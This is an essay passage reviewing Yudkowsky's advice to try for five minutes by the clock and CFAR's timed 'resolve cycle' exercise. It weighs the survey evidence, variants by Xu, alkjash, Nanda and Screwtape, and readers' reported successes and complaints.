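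Yudkowsky illustrates the point with his AI-box experiment, a game in which he played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk another player into letting him out. He imagines someone in the AI's role who brainstorms wacky ideas for five minutes, then decides that none is good enough because the other player can win by just saying no. This person can truthfully say they made an effort, but they treated the effort as the goal.

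Yudkowsky's remedy is a real intent to solve the problem, which he distinguishes from confidence. He argues that people who talk themselves into expecting success might not try very hard, and might forget why the problem was difficult and seize on a false solution. He wants people to keep the reasons for failure fully in mind while still intending to succeed. He expects this to be uncomfortable, and thinks people often grab a poor solution to escape the discomfort.

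Part of this can be taught. Yudkowsky says that people who can state exactly why something is impossible are often close to a solution, and anyone can spend part of their five minutes writing that reason down. Wanting to succeed is harder to teach. In HPMOR it comes from rivalry, when George decides the prank has to be better than anything Harry has done. Yudkowsky's own examples of what might keep a person going, pride and a threat to shoot their daughter, would be hard to use in teaching.

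It is also hard to test whether intent makes the difference. If someone fails, Yudkowsky can always say that they didn't really mean to succeed. His claim about the AI researchers is a prediction, and a sincere researcher would probably fail too, since he says in the same essay that a problem may need a year or five of study before it looks less impossible. The AI-box games don't show whether intent matters either. He won the first two, then lost two of the three he played for higher stakes, although he writes that he made a desperate effort. Nobody played the same games half-heartedly for comparison, and the players agreed to keep what happened secret.

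An experimenter could test the instruction by telling some people to try for five minutes and others to come back with a solution they would be willing to use. If the second group did better, that would support Yudkowsky's advice, even though nobody could check what the participants privately intended. The component experiment gives one reason to think that method matters too. Every group there promised to work hard for the highest total, yet the results still depended on what they did with the first five minutes. But a promise to an experimenter may be just the sort of dutiful agreement that Yudkowsky distrusts.

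The objection is most convincing for problems like Friendly AI, where an ordinary effort is unlikely to make progress. Yudkowsky says people should save attempts at the impossible for very special occasions, because losing hurts. Smaller problems don't seem to need that kind of resolve. Lucas and Nordgren's students had no pressing need for more Thanksgiving dishes but still thought of plenty.

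## The timer as a deadline: resolve cycles and rationalist practice

Harry's five minutes are a minimum, but some of Yudkowsky's readers now use them as a deadline and try to solve a problem before a timer rings. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area non-profit that runs workshops on thinking and planning, calls this exercise a resolve cycle.

Duncan Sabien (2021) gives the steps in CFAR's *Participant Handbook*. You choose a problem you would like to solve, large or small, set a timer for five minutes and try to solve it completely. Making a plan doesn't count. Anything left for later should be effortless and hard to get wrong, like opening a package you have ordered. If the problem isn't solved, you set the timer again and list next steps that each take five minutes or less. Then you set it a third time and do the most promising one.

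Suppose someone has wanted for years to learn to swim. In the first five minutes they find a beginners' class at the local pool and try to book it, but it is full until spring. In the second five minutes they list next actions, such as joining the waiting list, emailing a pool across town and asking a friend who swims well for help. In the third they message the friend and suggest Saturday. They still can't swim, and they could fail to turn up. Sabien aims for a solution that works even if you run on autopilot from then on, so they might also ask the friend to collect them from home.

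Mark Xu's *Resolve Cycles* (2020), part of a course on LessWrong, has a stricter version. The second timer is for making a plan that will solve the whole problem in five minutes, and the third is for carrying it out. The swimmer would probably fail at this, but in CFAR's version they could count a message to a friend as progress.

Both versions start with an attempt at a solution, which conflicts with Maier's edict. Trying a solution first lets the swimmer quickly learn that a class is full, but in a quarrel with a colleague, a clumsy first attempt may make things worse. Xu suggests that people who write an important email in five minutes show it to a friend before sending it.

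### Why a short limit might help

Sabien admits that the exercise can sound like advice from someone who doesn't want to help, and offers explanations for why it might work under the heading "Post-hoc and half-baked". One is that people censor their own ideas. Someone looking for a job doesn't usually consider forging a diploma, or trading favours until a chief executive owes them one. Sabien thinks a five-minute experiment makes it easier to drop this filter for a while. People can also distract themselves so much by asking how long a task will take and whether it is still worth doing that they get nowhere. They don't need to ask when they can lose only five minutes. Five minutes is also a small commitment for people who may not feel ready to take on a large project. Finally, the deadline creates a now-or-never feeling that helps them start on something they have been avoiding.

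Most of this also applies to Harry's rule. A five-minute minimum is as small a commitment as a five-minute deadline, and people can stop censoring their ideas without a deadline. Only the feeling of now or never depends on one. Sabien doesn't think everyone needs that feeling, and points out that children at play and people cooking a special meal for friends try hard without a time limit. Some people do their best work under harsh discipline, but others find that the pressure makes them worse.

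Xu's explanation is closer to Yudkowsky's complaint about people who try only in order to have tried. Xu quotes a passage by C. Terry Warner about tennis players who decide during a match that they are going to lose and start working on their excuses, perhaps by disputing calls or throwing a racket. Xu thinks people do something similar with their own problems, and that a resolve cycle helps because they refuse to accept any excuse for not finishing in five minutes. But such a short deadline gives someone who secretly wants to fail a good excuse, since nobody would blame a person for failing to find a job in five minutes.

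### Did the exercise come from the rule?

Sabien credits Kenzi Amodei with developing most of the technique while following up with people after workshops and helping them with their problems in pairs. Yudkowsky's name doesn't appear in the 2021 chapter or in *Resolve Cycles*, the version CFAR put on LessWrong in July 2022. The later version compares the timers to the school houses in Harry Potter, with bold Gryffindor for the first attempt and diligent Hufflepuff for the last. This is only weak evidence of HPMOR's influence, because so many people have read the original books.

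In an earlier CFAR document, *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys mentions that workshops taught people who noticed an important problem to spend "5 minutes (by an actual clock)" trying to solve it. Harry uses the same phrase when he tells the twins to take "an actual clock." Keys doesn't cite Yudkowsky, but the wording is so close that CFAR's teachers probably picked up the rule from him, directly or through his readers. Amodei may then have added the sequence of three timers, though no CFAR document confirms this.

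Others made the connection openly. In January 2018 a blogger called alkjash published *Day 2* of Hammertime, a thirty-part course in practical rationality. *Day 2* opens with Yoda's "There is no try" and then quotes the line about the fate of humanity from Yudkowsky's invented *Star Wars* outtake. alkjash, who admitted to a habit of renaming things, called the exercise a Yoda timer and noted that CFAR's name for it was a resolve cycle. LessWrong's *Five minute timers* page lists Yudkowsky's essays and the chapter about the twins alongside CFAR's exercise. So readers see Yudkowsky's writing and the exercise as related, whatever Amodei had in mind.

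The exercise also retains Harry's rule. Sabien writes that after a few resolve cycles, people learn to be suspicious of anyone who claims, without having tried, that a problem can't be solved in five minutes.

### CFAR's evidence

Sabien labels each technique in the handbook with a level of confidence. Resolve cycles are "anecdotally strong", meaning they have little or no formal research behind them but CFAR has refined them using feedback from participants. The label is candid, but readers can't check the "strong" part because Sabien says the exercise works "shockingly often" without reporting how many people tried it or how many problems they solved.

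The chapter ends with some psychological research, none of it about five-minute timers. Sabien cites an article by Monsell (2003) on switching between tasks. People perform much worse just after a switch, and slightly worse while another switch is possible. This is a reason to work on one thing at a time, and it could also be a reason to avoid short timers, since a person who does six resolve cycles on six different problems has to switch five times.

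According to Sabien, Robert Boice found that prolific academics often wrote for at least fifteen minutes every day, while less productive ones tended to write occasionally and for longer. When the less productive professors started writing briefly each day, they wrote more and had more ideas. This supports using short sessions to get started, but Boice's professors returned to their writing day after day and weren't expected to finish it in one session.

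Sabien also cites Albert Bandura on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at what they set out to do. People with more of it tend to take on new challenges and persist when things get difficult. Solving a few old problems during an exercise might well increase this belief, but the research Sabien describes is correlational and doesn't test such an exercise.

Keys measured self-efficacy. CFAR surveyed people shortly before they attended a four-day workshop in 2014 or 2015, and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their self-efficacy rose by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 56th percentile of the original group. They reported larger improvements in how they approached projects, but no change in income or hours worked.

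Even the small rise in self-efficacy may be an overestimate. If the people who didn't reply hadn't changed at all, the average rise would be only 0.11. There was no control group, so some participants might have become more confident anyway. Keys found that older participants started with slightly higher self-efficacy, by about 0.03 standard deviations per year of age, which would explain only a small part of the increase.

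The survey can't isolate the effect of the five-minute exercise, because participants learned many techniques over the four days. Keys points out that they might also have benefited from making a friend or from thinking of themselves differently after attending. A small randomised trial in 2012 had also found a rise in self-efficacy, but it too tested the workshop as a whole. And the questionnaire measured whether people expected to overcome challenges, not how many they had overcome.

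It is also unclear what the deadline adds. Time pressure didn't seem to sharpen the judgment of Raab and colleagues' chess players. But chess players in an experiment have no trouble getting started, which is where CFAR's deadline should help most. In *Inappropriate time pressures often harm creative work*, Andy Matuschak similarly recommends, from experience, sketching eight ideas in eight minutes when you don't know where to take a design next, but warns that a deadline on a major project can just make you feel like a failure if you are in no state to meet it.

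Researchers could test the deadline's effect by giving two groups the same problems and the same five minutes, and telling only one group that it had to finish. They would need to include some tasks that people had been putting off, because a new laboratory puzzle gives nobody a reason to procrastinate.

### Vinegar, chores and a job

The comments on *Day 2* give a good idea of how people use the timer. One reader had spent years avoiding anything that called for white vinegar, because the lid on the bottle was annoying to open. Twenty seconds into the timer, the reader realised that another brand must have a different lid. Another commenter, who helped to teach CFAR's class, said the instructors liked to tell a story about a participant whose problem was not having a job, and who called a friend and had one within five minutes.

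These successes come from a selected group. alkjash told readers to begin with their five easiest problems and to share their most successful results, so people who got nothing done before the timer rang had less reason to comment. Some still reported failures. One reader, who never watched the films on their watchlist, thought of eight possible remedies in five minutes but didn't solve the problem.

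The most telling comment came from a reader who had rated none of their problems as very easy, because they would already have fixed any that were. They then cleared the bags from around their closet door, found that they could tidy their tea drawer by combining boxes without throwing any tea away, and started on three other problems. They concluded that five minutes was longer than they had thought. The reader had treated a problem's persistence as evidence that it was hard, which is the mistake Yudkowsky's rule should catch.

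The timer was useful even for some chores that couldn't be finished before it ran out. One reader had kitchen clutter that had sat for more than two years. They knew that cleaning it up would take much longer than five minutes, but five minutes was enough to make a plan and find the motivation to begin.

A deadline also favours quick actions, and spending money is one of the quickest. A commenter who had been to CFAR workshops said that many of their best resolve cycles consisted of ordering something on Amazon. This is fine for a white noise machine, but Xu warns against buying a car in five minutes, unless you have already chosen one and are only putting off the purchase.

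In *Day 12* of the course, alkjash extended the idea to absurdly short deadlines for bigger tasks, such as a month to write a novel. In support, alkjash tells a story about a mathematics tournament for younger students. Five older students, including alkjash, took one round alone and without scratch paper, and each beat every team of four to six. alkjash then practised with half the usual time and won the senior tournament twice. But the five were older and much more experienced, so it isn't clear how much the practice at speed contributed.

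A reader of the same post had been thinking idly about a technical problem for two hours. They then told themselves that someone they cared about would die unless they found a workable solution in five minutes, and they found a good one within two minutes. The earlier thinking may have contributed much to the solution, and the reader warned that the threat was probably too extreme for many people.

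alkjash also recommended the timer for things that people normally do in seconds, such as planning the day or thanking someone. Here the five minutes are a minimum again. The same alarm can make a person hurry or slow down, depending on which of the two they find harder.

### Ideas, meetings and a salary question

In *Post 28* (2020), a blog essay on creativity, Nanda uses the timer to separate having ideas from judging them. Nanda is a perfectionist who tends to throw away half-formed ideas, and so spends the full five minutes writing ideas down and judges them only afterwards. If nothing comes, it is acceptable to stare at the blank page until the timer rings. This version keeps Harry's minimum and uses the time limit only to stay focused. Nanda says the exact length is arbitrary and four or six minutes would work equally well, but a single default saves the effort of choosing.

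The essay also includes a simple test for sceptics. They spend five minutes listing the problems in their lives, then cross off any that they are confident they have spent five focused minutes trying to solve. Nanda expects the remaining list to be embarrassingly long. A long list would show that people seldom follow the rule, but they would still have to try the rule on those problems to learn whether it works.

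For group discussions, Nanda suggests that everyone spend five minutes writing ideas alone before sharing them, so that the first speaker doesn't set the direction. Maier's research on how groups settle on an early solution gives a reason to think this would help. Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer who has used the five-minute technique in meetings at work, compares it to think-pair-share, in which people think alone for a set time, talk in pairs for twice as long, and then talk as a group for four times as long. Starting with five minutes, that takes 35 minutes, so it suits important decisions better than routine agenda items.

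*Thinking By The Clock*, by the pseudonymous Screwtape, focuses more on noticing when to stop and think. People in conversation usually answer within a second or two, and Screwtape had learned to cut thoughts short to keep up. During a friendly job interview, someone from human resources asked what salary Screwtape wanted, in the same tone as the earlier small talk. Screwtape had a figure ready and nearly gave it, but tried to put the question off, then paused the conversation for thirty seconds to think. Five minutes of silence would have been very odd, but thirty seconds was enough to avoid an automatic answer. Screwtape doesn't say whether the pause led to a better salary.

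People have also tried five minutes on much larger questions. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a conversation at an online conference led one beginner to spend five minutes on how to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. They came up with a proposal and later learned that it seemed to exist on LessWrong already. Thinking for yourself first may waste effort in this way, but only five minutes of it, and it is mildly encouraging that someone else had thought the idea worth writing down.

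LessWrong members still refer to the exercise. Posts that link to CFAR's *Resolve Cycles* include a "Procrastination Drill" from July 2025 and the announcement of a meetup on rationality techniques in Austin in January 2026. *Puzzle Cycles*, Screwtape's party game from 2023, gives players five minutes to solve a puzzle before they pass it to someone else. EquiStamp's *resolve-cycles* software guides people through the steps, though its listing showed no installations. These examples don't show how many people use the timer regularly.

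### Too short to think, and too many of them

One person who tried an online timer built for resolve cycles found that five minutes was just long enough to write down the thoughts they already had. They needed about 25 minutes to do any real thinking but were less likely to start if they planned to spend that long, so they decided to try ten.

This is a serious complaint about using the timer for anything that needs new ideas. Lucas and Nordgren's students still had good ideas after ten minutes, so someone who stops at the five-minute deadline could miss good ideas. Harry's rule lets people continue. CFAR's exercise does too, up to a point, but it moves them on to five-minute actions when they might do better to keep thinking. Repeating the whole exercise isn't an easy solution either, since Sabien warns that too many cycles without enough of a break can be exhausting, and Xu suggests no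 more than one an hour.

Screwtape made a different complaint in *Just Another Five Minutes*, posted in November 2025. Screwtape's job was to support local rationality groups, and a typical day might contain 31 tasks, only one of which took more than five minutes. Most of the tasks were useful, such as paying organisers back for food or correcting a website, but the ambitious projects Screwtape had written down years earlier were still mostly unfinished.

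Thirty five-minute tasks take only two and a half hours, so the lost time can't be the whole problem. Message notifications repeatedly interrupt the post, and Monsell's work on task switching suggests why that would be disruptive. Resolve cycles didn't create the messages, but Screwtape had worked with people who believed in doing any five-minute task at once. Someone who follows that policy lets other people decide what they do next. Ignoring small tasks causes problems too. Near the end of the post, Screwtape finds a message that had gone unanswered for weeks and would have taken five minutes to deal with.

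A reader of *Day 2* had proposed a sensible compromise of doing one big thing every morning and scattering timers through the rest of the day. Screwtape has also used a clock to set aside time for large problems. Before changing careers, and before deciding whether to move to a big city, Screwtape cleared a few weekends and worked on the decision for two whole days, timed with a stopwatch. In *Thinking By The Clock*, Screwtape explains why, using the example of a guitar that spent years in closets and under beds. Screwtape could truthfully claim to have played for years, but doubts that the first ten included more than a hundred hours of playing, and suspects that many people who have thought about a problem for years have spent similarly little time on it.
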